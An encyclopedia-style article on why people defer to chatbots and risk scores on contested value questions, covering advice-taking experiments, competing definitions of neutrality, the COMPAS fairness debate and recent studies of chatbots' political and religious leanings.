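# Perceived machine neutrality and unwarranted deference to AI judgments on contested questions

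## What deferring to a machine means

Deferring means adopting a judgment because of its source rather than because one has weighed the reasons for it. People defer to doctors, road maps and software. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have measured how much people rely on automated aids, mostly on tasks where someone could check the aid's output against a right answer. People now also ask chatbots about careers, marriages and how to vote, which are questions the facts often don't settle. Many people also believe machines don't take sides, which may make a machine's answer seem like a way to resolve a disagreement.

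Suppose a brother and sister disagree about their mother, who is eighty-three and has fallen twice. The sister lives nearby and thinks a move into a care home is overdue. The brother thinks their mother would hate it. After a month of arguing, they describe the situation to a chatbot and ask which of them is right. It recommends the move and gives a paragraph of reasons. They book a visit to the home, and neither raises the subject again.

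The case is invented, but families do quarrel over such decisions, and people do bring chatbots into their quarrels. Fortune (2022) described a woman who moved her ailing mother from Tennessee to Virginia and found the tension with her two brothers more scarring than her mother's decline. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* summarises a May 2026 survey in which 31% of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes had used it for family issues. Volpe's *The couples using ChatGPT as their therapist* describes a husband who opened a group chat with his wife and ChatGPT to settle an argument about weekend plans, and instructed the chatbot to act as a neutral mediator.

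When the brother in the invented case stops arguing, several different things may have happened. The paragraph may have raised a point he hadn't considered, such as that a fall at night could leave his mother on the floor until morning. If that point convinced him, and would have convinced him in a leaflet too, he is responding to reasons. Or he may have skimmed the paragraph and concluded that the move must be right because the chatbot recommended it, which is deference. Or he may still think the move is a mistake but have been tired of fighting and agreed beforehand to accept whatever the chatbot recommended. In that case he hasn't changed his mind, and the siblings have used the chatbot to settle the dispute, much as they might have tossed a coin.

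Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, use two examples to show the difference between deferring to someone and weighing their reasons. When a prominent physicist teaches us that matter has more than four phases, we believe it because the physicist seems to know, and few of us could check. When a friend points out that a downhill mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat, paved commute, we can see the point for ourselves, so it hardly matters what the friend knows about bicycles or even whether we trust them.

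The two often mix. The brother might be half persuaded by the point about night-time falls and half by the fact that the chatbot sided with his sister. Philosophers disagree about whether "deference" should cover such cases or only those where the source's word replaces all other reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes how a machine's output may either replace the user's own reasons or join them as one reason among others. On either reading, a person defers to the extent that the source's say-so changes their mind. Whether anyone ought to defer on a moral question is a separate and much older dispute.

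When a coin toss settles a quarrel, the loser keeps his opinion and his dignity, because nobody claims the coin is right. The toss can also help people find out what they want, since they may notice that the result disappoints them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbots leave less room for this, because their answers are specific and confident where a traditional oracle's were ambiguous. People can also use a confident answer against the other party. TIME reported that some young people use AI-backed answers as "receipts", proof that they are right, and especially like to do so with their parents. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), the family therapist Faith Drew describes bringing a chatbot into a couple's argument as "triangulation", which means recruiting a third party to ease tension between two people. Drew sees some value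 in it, so long as neither partner loses sight of the other. In the care-home case, the sister might defer while the brother merely gives in, and an onlooker who saw only the booked visit couldn't tell the difference.

### Value-laden questions and contested judgments

Part of the siblings' question is factual: how likely their mother is to fall again within the year, how much the home would lower that risk, and what it would cost. These things may be hard to answer, but better records would help with all of them. The siblings also have to decide how much her mornings in her own kitchen are worth against the risk of a broken hip. That makes their question value-laden, meaning that its answer depends partly on what matters and how much, so facts alone cannot settle it.

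Most questions that people argue about mix facts and values in this way. By comparing towns, researchers could study whether a night-time curfew for teenagers lowers crime, but not whether the drop in crime is worth the loss of liberty, most of it borne by teenagers who would have done nothing wrong. Two voters could agree on the exact size of the drop and still vote opposite ways. Similarly, a court setting bail can ask how likely a defendant is to be arrested again before trial, but it must also decide what likelihood justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted.

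Advice can hide the values behind it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a parent who is offered a promotion that would cut into time with the children. An adviser might recommend turning it down because being present is how one cares for children, or because saying no now keeps one free for a bigger offer later. Those reasons reflect very different values. An adviser who puts family first might instead recommend taking the job, since the money will support the family in the long run. So a person who adopts only the verdict may not know which values it was based on.

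People do seem to care about an adviser's reasons when they choose whom to ask. Park and colleagues gave 121 participants three AI advisers to choose from across eight everyday dilemmas. The most frequent choice, at 40%, was the adviser that reasoned from the participant's own priorities and then recommended the opposite of what those priorities seemed to favour. This shows whom people prefer to consult, but not whether they go on to weigh the adviser's reasons.

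A contested judgment is an answer to a value-laden question on which informed people continue to disagree. The care home and the curfew both require one. Whether to ruin a pair of shoes to pull a child out of a pond is a value-laden question, since the answer depends on children mattering more than shoes, but it isn't contested because nobody well informed argues about it. Some lasting disputes aren't about values at all. Two geologists may disagree for decades over the age of a rock. Continued disagreement doesn't prove that no right answer exists, only that the parties have no answer they both accept.

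### The systems people consult

Three kinds of system recur in this field, and each gives people something different to defer to. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an event is, such as a missed loan payment or a new arrest, and a person then decides what to do about it. With an automated decision system, the output is itself the decision (a refused benefit, a deleted post) unless somebody intervenes. The person affected can accept the decision without agreeing with it, or contest it. The newest kind is the chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language.

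Much of the evidence on reliance comes from before chatbots were common. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that studies of AI-assisted decisions surged around 2020 and typically used models that predict a single label. A user can easily accept or reject a label, but an LLM's answer might include arguments for both options or recommend one with more or less confidence, and the user can adopt an argument while ignoring the recommendation. Influence can also build over many exchanges, with no single moment when the user decides.

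Scores and chatbots also differ in how clearly they separate estimates from value judgments. A judge who sees a score of seven out of ten can tell that she still has to decide what a seven justifies. A chatbot's paragraph on the care home can combine the estimate of risk and the weighing of safety against independence in one sentence, and a reader may not notice which part is which.

The way people phrase their requests to chatbots invites deference. Cheng and colleagues separate requests for a verdict ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?") from requests for help in reaching one, such as asking what factors might bear on the manager's fairness. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, they found that more than 90% of personal prompts seeking a reading of someone's behaviour or a normative judgment asked for the verdict itself. Among 52 people who donated their chat histories,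 the odds that a subjective personal message asked for a verdict, a decision or a ready-made text rose by about 40% a year, although such requests did not grow as a share of all the donors' messages. People who ask for a verdict don't necessarily adopt it, and researchers need an experiment to find out whether they do, because chat logs often don't show what the user did next.

### How researchers measure reliance

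The standard experiment is the judge-advisor design. A participant (the "judge") gives an answer, sees advice, and answers again. When the answers are numbers, the weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the sister puts her mother's chance of another fall this year at 40%, an adviser puts it at 80%, and she revises her estimate to 60%. She has moved 20 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so her weight on advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 40% and 1 if she had moved to 80%.

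People usually move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. If two estimates are independent and about equally good, averaging them, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5, usually brings a person closer to the truth. By that standard, people in these experiments tend to give advice too little weight.

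The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, this removed 2.33% of the answers. Some people move past the advice, and researchers commonly cut those values down to 1, as in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. A more serious problem is that averages can hide differences between people. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half the people ignore it and the other half adopt it completely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats this old warning about mixtures of strategies. The distinction matters for deference because only the second group contains people who gave up their own estimate entirely.

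The weight people place on advice also doesn't show why they changed their view. Landes and colleagues tested this by varying the reasons while keeping the recommendation fixed. Participants marked their view of an everyday dilemma on a slider, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle after getting a better offer. They then read a chatbot's recommendation and marked the slider again. Some saw sensible reasons, some saw only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons involving sentient laptops. If the reasons were what persuaded people, sensible ones should have moved them further than no reasons, but they did not. The researchers interpreted this as deference, with a check for obvious nonsense. That is a fair reading, though a bare recommendation might also prompt people to think of their own reasons, which would affect the slider in the same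 way.

When a judgment is yes or no, researchers can't measure deference by how far someone's answer moves towards the advice. They can instead count how often people switch from their first answer to the advised one. They can also skip the first answer, give randomly chosen groups opposite advice, and compare the groups' answers afterwards. If 70% approve of an action after advice in favour and 40% approve after advice against, the difference due to the advice is 30 percentage points. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, used this second design to study judgments about whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They analysed the answers of 767 people who could correctly recall both the advice and its source. The design can't identify which individuals changed their minds, and without a third group that gets no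 advice, it can't show which of the two messages shifted people's answers.

It does avoid relying on people's own accounts of what influenced them. In that experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they believed they would have made on their own still differed according to which advice they had read.

### When reliance is too much

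All these methods measure how much a machine influences people's judgments. Judging whether that influence is excessive requires a standard, and for many tasks the standard is a set of known correct answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives the usual definitions, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. If a program marks a scan as clear and a later biopsy finds a tumour, a doctor who accepted the program's result relied on it too much, whatever the doctor's reasoning was.

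The definitions depend on knowing which advice was incorrect. In the care home case, the brother and sister would disagree about that, and so would any two informed people who weigh safety and independence differently.

Researchers have looked for substitutes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance in open-ended domains by whether the user reached their goal and stayed well. That helps when the user has one clear goal. But the siblings want different things for their mother, and if she ends up safer but lonelier, someone still has to decide whether the outcome was good. Another possible substitute is agreement with other people. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, participants judged the same 24 faces for age and for trustworthiness, and the advice on trustworthiness was the average rating from 199 earlier participants.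 Someone who moves towards that average agrees more closely with the earlier participants, but on a contested judgment this doesn't guarantee that they are right.

The gap is more troublesome because people may rely on advice more when there is no correct answer to check it against. Bailey and colleagues found that when advisers were described neutrally, participants gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain estimates than on objective ones. The subjective or uncertain category includes stock forecasts, which can eventually be checked, so the result applies only loosely to moral and political questions.

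One could call deference unwarranted, whatever its outcome, when the person lacks good reason to think the source is more likely to be right than they are. With the scan, a doctor can look up how often the program has missed tumours, but the brother has no similar record to check because no one has a list of care-home decisions that he and his sister would grade the same way.

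## What neutrality could mean for a machine

Even without a record to check, the brother may trust the chatbot because it isn't on his side or his sister's. Whether that is a good reason depends on what he means by neutral. People use the word in at least five senses, and an answer that is neutral in one sense can be one-sided in another. The debate over whether abortion should be legal illustrates the differences.

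In the simplest sense, a machine is neutral if it has no personal stake in the question. A chatbot can't become pregnant and has no congregation or voters to please, though the company that sells it has customers and regulators. But a source without a stake can still take a side. A retired judge with nothing to gain either way might conclude that abortion should be legal, or that it shouldn't.

"Neutral" can also mean applying the same rule to everyone. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this uniform neutrality. A chatbot that is neutral in this sense gives users in Texas and California the same answer on abortion, even if that answer is that abortion should be banned.

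In a more demanding sense, an answer is neutral if it has equal effect, moving people no further towards one side than the other. Suppose a chatbot mentions that most abortions in the United States take place in the first three months of pregnancy. This is true and relevant, but it may soften opponents of abortion more than it unsettles supporters, in which case a chatbot aiming for equal effect would have to leave it out. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to the idea that a neutral machine should never persuade anyone, because such a machine would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds.

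Equal space for each side is easier to check, because anyone can count the words. But somebody has to decide what the sides are. Many Americans want abortion to be legal in some circumstances and illegal in others, and an answer that gives one equal paragraph to each extreme leaves them out.

Neutrality could mean equal approval, with the people who disagree as the judges. An answer is neutral if both sides think about equally well of it. Giving each side equal space doesn't guarantee that. Stray and colleagues found that an answer on abortion with one short paragraph for each side got 26% less approval from conservatives than an answer that argued only the conservative case. They attribute such drops to readers who objected to the other side being included at all.

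### Trust in impersonal rules

The idea that a procedure can be fairer than a person is much older than computers. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers turned cost-benefit analysis into a fixed procedure while railways, utilities and rival agencies were fighting its dams and canals. The engineers could then point to a number instead of their own opinion.

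Scientists had their own reasons for distrusting judgment. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison's *Objectivity* (2007) describes a nineteenth-century ideal they call mechanical objectivity, which meant recording nature without the observer's interference. The physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing splashes of liquid as perfectly symmetrical. When he photographed them, he found irregularities that he had been leaving out of his drawings.

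Rules and cameras restrain the person who uses them, which helps if that person is biased or corrupt, but they don't restrain whoever chose the rule. The Corps, for example, still had to decide which benefits of a dam to count.

### How a score hides a value choice

A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial can make two mistakes: jailing someone harmless or releasing someone dangerous. Let p be the chance that the defendant is dangerous, C_FP the cost of detaining a harmless person (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of releasing a dangerous one (a false negative). The expected cost of detaining is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of releasing is p × C_FN. Detaining has the lower expected cost when

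p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a score puts a defendant's risk at 30%. If releasing a dangerous person is four times as bad as detaining a harmless one, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 20%, including this defendant. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and the judge should release the same defendant with the same score.

If a form prints "high risk" next to 30%, whoever designed the form has partly chosen the threshold for the judge. The formula also contains value judgments. It treats jailing a dangerous person as doing no harm, and it puts a lost month of freedom and an assault on the same scale.

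The best-known dispute over such scores concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups, since Black and white defendants with that score reoffended at about the same rate.

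Both sides had a reasonable idea of neutrality. Northpointe defended something like the same rule for all, and ProPublica something like equal effect. Later in 2016, two papers proved that a score generally can't satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates: Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

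A small example shows why. Take two groups of 100 people, and suppose that 50 people in group A will reoffend and 20 in group B. A score catches 60% of future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In group A it catches 30 people, so it must flag 50, and 20 of those are harmless. In group B it catches 12, so it must flag 20, and 8 are harmless. The score has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 harmless people in group A, or 40%, but only 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10%. Chouldechova's general formula is

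false positive rate = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) / v] × c

where r is the group's rate of reoffending, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. If v and c are the same for both groups and r is not, the false positive rates have to differ. The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the score never makes a mistake, and courts can't count on either. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to give up, and better data won't make that choice.

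### Impossible, but a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible for any source, human or machine. A commitment to neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance and civility, over others. The midpoint between left and right is not neutral either, because moderate views are also political views. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Even if a source were neutral, no one could confirm it, because its intentions are hidden and the consequences of its answers are uncertain. Language models add technical problems. Their training data and the people who rate their answers have leanings, and because models generate text partly at random, a model that is balanced on average can still give a one-sided answer.

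The claim about silence is one of the weaker points, because it depends on knowing which side is stronger, and on abortion that varies by state. None of these points shows that all answers are equally partisan. A chatbot that lays out the main arguments about abortion has chosen what to include, but it has clearly favoured one side less than a chatbot that writes a campaign leaflet. Fisher and colleagues accept this, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

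Four of these concern a single answer. Asked whether abortion should be legal, a chatbot could refuse to answer, offer a related fact (such as the year the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*), set out every reasonable view, or take a side and label the answer as biased. Three more concern a system's behaviour as a whole: treating all users alike, mirroring each user's own views, or publishing its known leanings in something like a nutrition label. The eighth concerns the market, where many systems with different biases might balance one another.

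Each approach to neutrality has drawbacks. Refusing to answer can keep people from learning their rights. Setting out every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and it can give weak positions undeserved credibility. A chatbot can't both treat all users alike and mirror each one. Labels that disclose bias help people choose a system, but a biased model can still influence users who know about its bias.

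When Fisher and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its answers to questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, even though the researchers thought direct answers were appropriate there. These percentages are rough because an AI model classified the answers, and it agreed with human checkers on only 75% of a small sample.

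### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues made equal approval measurable. For a question on which two groups disagree, they score each group's approval of each answer from 0 to 1. They then discard any answer if one group likes an alternative better and the other likes that alternative no less. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two groups' approval, a point the researchers call maximum equal approval. Without the restriction to the frontier, an answer that both groups dislike equally could also count as neutral.

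The study covered 20 American policy issues that depend on values, including abortion, gun control, the death penalty and school vouchers. Each issue had ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan in either direction. Five models answered every question in their default manner, in about 150 words. GPT 5.4 wrote three more answers to each question: one for each side, and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers in total.

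The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They gave each answer seven ratings, for qualities such as approval, fairness and trust, for a total of 208,152. The table gives average approval. Participants were asked whether they approved of the answer, and 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree".

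| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

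Four of the five default answers did better with liberals, GPT's by the widest margin. Grok's had almost no gap between the two sides, but neither liked them much, and they reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than three.

Balance also lowered partisans' ratings less than one might expect. Conservatives rated answers arguing their own side 0.74 and balanced ones 0.68, while liberals rated them 0.75 and 0.69. When the researchers asked whether an answer was fair, the difference was 2% or less. A company could therefore offer balanced answers without losing many partisan users. Abortion is an exception among conservatives, and moving police funding to social services is a milder one among liberals, whose ratings on that issue were 14% lower for balanced answers.

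The averages hide considerable variation between issues. On school vouchers, and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the default answers received higher approval from conservatives. Participants also approved less of answers to heated questions than of answers to calm ones, so tests that use only survey-style wording may overstate approval of the models' answers.

The design has limits. Participants judged answers to questions other people had asked, and the balanced answers followed strict instructions on length and order, so the results support a format more than any model. It is also unclear what counts as a side. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Stray and colleagues reply that a position deserves space when enough people hold it, so their rule depends on an idea's popularity rather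 than its quality.

A deeper worry is that both sides might approve of a wrong answer. The researchers expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave that for future work. This is a serious worry for someone like the brother. An answer that he and his sister both approve of might help them stay on speaking terms, but their approval alone gives him little reason to think it is more likely to be right than he is.

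### Which way chatbots lean

Measurements of political lean in 2026 disagree. Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen questions for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* and limited each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, including endorsements of single-payer health care and the abolition of the electoral college. Google's Gemini offered both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Arya, a chatbot that the social media site Gab advertises as conservative, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

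*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse for OpenAI before Sweden's September election. The researchers had six models do 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, on 107 policy proposals, and collected more than 146,000 usable texts. OpenAI's model was the most even-handed, and its texts were mostly neutral or mixed on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok was the least even-handed and differed clearly from the others on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.2 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other five averaged about zero.

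The Post asked questions in English about American politics and limited answers to thirty words, while the Swedish team set writing tasks in Swedish and allowed several hundred words. Thirty words leaves little space for two sides, and Anthropic complained to the Post that Claude usually has more room for context, although Gemini managed to present both sides within the limit. The two tests also used different versions of OpenAI's model.

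The lean a model shows can also depend on what the user asks for. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that every model tested would argue either side of a policy question on request. When a user wanted advice on a real decision, the models followed the user's stated preference less and revealed more of their own default opinions. A test based on essay-writing may therefore miss a lean that appears when people ask what to do.

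*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release from Chalmers University of Technology, reports the Swedish researchers' claim that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics. That claim needs some care because, although the centre-left Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction. The parties could also score only −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, while a model that wrote balanced texts scored about 0, so it would come out closest to whichever party most often gave a mild answer, whatever that party stood for. An AI model classified the texts, and human coders had not completed the planned check when the researchers published.

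Some tests come closer to measuring how chatbots affect users' views. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* summarises a Financial Times analysis in which chatbots discussed 61 topics with simulated users. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, and the models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. On average, all of them drew hardliners on both sides away from the extremes. Because the users were simulated, real people might not move in the same way.

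Other biases don't fall on a left-right scale. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes a Dutch test in which chatbots matched voters with parties. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first. They rarely suggested several other parties, even to voters whose views matched those parties perfectly.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo found that chatbots tend to favour whatever policy already exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a political staffer asking whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would lose 1% of their emissions savings. The chatbot advised against the pause when it was a new proposal, but advised keeping it when it was already in force and the staffer asked about repeal. Across six chatbots and 28,800 answers, the models backed a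 measure about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new. The study didn't cover abortion, but a chatbot with the same habit there would favour a ban in states that have one and legal access in states that allow it. It would apply the same rule everywhere, yet each side would have grounds for complaint in some states.

Religion allows an unusually clean test of equal treatment, because researchers can reverse the question. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a user had held one religious identity for life and felt drawn to another, then swapped the two. They used 14 identities, including atheist and agnostic, which made 182 ordered pairs. An AI judge, checked against six human raters, scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). The researchers would have counted a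 model as consistent if it discouraged every conversion or encouraged every one. All the models treated some religions better than others. On average, they were more encouraging about joining Catholicism, Sikhism or the Bahá'í Faith than about leaving them, and the reverse was true for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses.

The researchers decline to call this bias, and they have a point. Religions differ in how readily they accept converts and in what they ask of members, so a careful human adviser might also treat some switches differently from others. Treating every switch identically is one sense of neutrality, but here it could conflict with giving good advice.

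A chatbot can also favour a view by never mentioning the alternative. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, gave 27 models 150 everyday questions about topics such as grief, marriage and honesty, and counted any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader. The models brought up religion less often than a sample of 1,125 Americans expected, especially on practical troubles such as addiction and family conflict. The researchers chose the 150 questions with the largest gaps from a pool of 343, so the results overstate the typical gap. Still, a user would find the omission hard to notice. Someone who asks how to cope with a death and reads about therapists and support groups may find nothing partisan in the answer, even though a priest or an imam would have been an obvious suggestion for many people.

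### Neutrality as a legal requirement

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This is mostly a standard of intent, which Fisher and colleagues consider impossible to verify fully. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts and obtain documentation from vendors. Documents can show what a company told its model to do, but they may not reveal an unintended lean. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots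 tested with political quizzes, only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

AI companies have also published their own bias tests. In November 2025 Anthropic described a test that gives a model the same task from opposing political perspectives, such as an essay for each party's health policy, and compares the quality of the two responses. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness. It checks whether the model applies the same rule to both sides, but not what the model says to someone who asks whether abortion should be legal. OpenAI's test comes closer to testing this, with about 500 questions worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Stray and colleagues object that the companies' tests consider only the American left-right divide, leave out human judges and don't rigorously define terms such as "balance" and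 "bias".

OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in everyday use showed any political bias. Eight months later the Post found one-sided arguments in 80% of the answers from the company's model, a result that OpenAI told Schaul it couldn't replicate. Besides using different models and methods, the two percentages were based on different kinds of responses. OpenAI counted all of ChatGPT's responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics, while the Post asked only political questions.

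## Why machines look neutral

Few people who ask a chatbot for advice have read a test of its political lean, so those who think it is neutral must have got that impression elsewhere. Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### A shortcut about machines

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar argued in 2008 that people often judge online information by features of the interface. A label showing that a machine wrote or chose something can prompt the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machine output is objective and accurate. Sundar was building on a 2001 experiment he ran with Clifford Nass, in which readers found news more credible when they thought a machine, rather than a journalist, had selected it.

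In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) tested whether the shortcut depends on what people already believe. They had 160 people make airline reservations with an agent that appeared to be either a human or a machine. People were more willing to give the machine their credit card details, especially if they already believed strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy. That belief made no difference to what they gave the human agent. The heuristic therefore seems to need both a cue on the screen and a prior belief that the cue triggers. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults fact-checks by a human or an AI and similarly found that trust depended on how far the interface triggered the heuristic. But trusting a machine with a card number is very different from believing it is neutral on a contested question such as abortion.

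Measuring the heuristic raises a similar problem. *Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) used three surveys with 1,129 people to develop a seven-item scale of how strongly someone holds the belief. It also identified six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Only "fair" is close to neutrality, and a person could have great faith in machines because they are fast and skilled, without thinking about whether they are neutral.

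*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) tested whether an AI byline reduces the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see balanced coverage as biased against them. Americans read an article on a contested issue, gun regulation, with three arguments for it and three against. The byline named a journalist, an AI or both. When it named only the AI, readers rated the author as less biased, by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first study (408 people) and 0.38 in the second (789 people).

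The effect appeared only among people who disliked AI or had moderate views of it. Those who already liked AI saw about as much bias under its byline as under the journalist's, although the researchers had expected the effect to be strongest among them. The researchers suggest that the sceptics hadn't expected a machine to write so professionally and judged it more favourably as a result.

Both studies took place in autumn 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, so novelty may have mattered. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 233 people, in which attributing a tweet to an AI news bot or a human journalist made no overall difference to how biased or objective it seemed. People who endorsed the machine heuristic saw less bias, but the source made a difference only among those who endorsed it most strongly. Some people who score high on a machine-heuristic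 scale may simply be more inclined to believe what they read.

### Expecting no mistakes

Someone who thinks a machine can't make mistakes has little reason to wonder whether it favours one side. Researchers call this belief the perfect automation schema. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) provides the classic evidence, from people using a program that helped them look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. At first, participants considered the program reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even programs that performed well, unless the researchers had explained why the program might go wrong. The explanation restored trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

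People differ in how much trust they lose when a machine makes an error. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015), Stephanie Merritt and colleagues distinguished high expectations of machines from all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is useless. Only all-or-none thinking was associated with a larger loss of trust after errors.

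Dzindolet's task had a correct answer, because the photograph either contained a soldier or didn't. The brother and sister can't check a chatbot's answer about whether their mother should move in the same way, so people might go on expecting perfection for longer on contested questions than on others. The siblings could still notice if the chatbot gave the wrong fee for the care home, but the soldier experiments don't show whether such an error would also make them doubt its judgment about safety and independence. Most regular users have also seen a chatbot get something wrong by now, so this explanation is probably weaker for chatbots than for risk scores, whose errors the person reading the score may never see.

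### No motive to suspect

The sister lives near her mother and would drive much less if her mother moved into a home. The brother may discount her argument for the move because of this, even if the argument is good. If the chatbot makes the same argument, he can't suspect it of that motive.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on this inference. Moral compliance here means enforcing a moral rule that somebody else has already set, such as a ban on forced labour among a company's suppliers. In one experiment, 299 people read about a bank that had given such a job to either an AI or an executive. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI 3.02 for ulterior motives and the executive 4.36. They also rated the arrangement more favourably with the AI (5.24) than with the executive (4.21). But the researchers had told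 everyone that the bank paid its executives according to profits, so the story itself gave the executive a motive to cheat.

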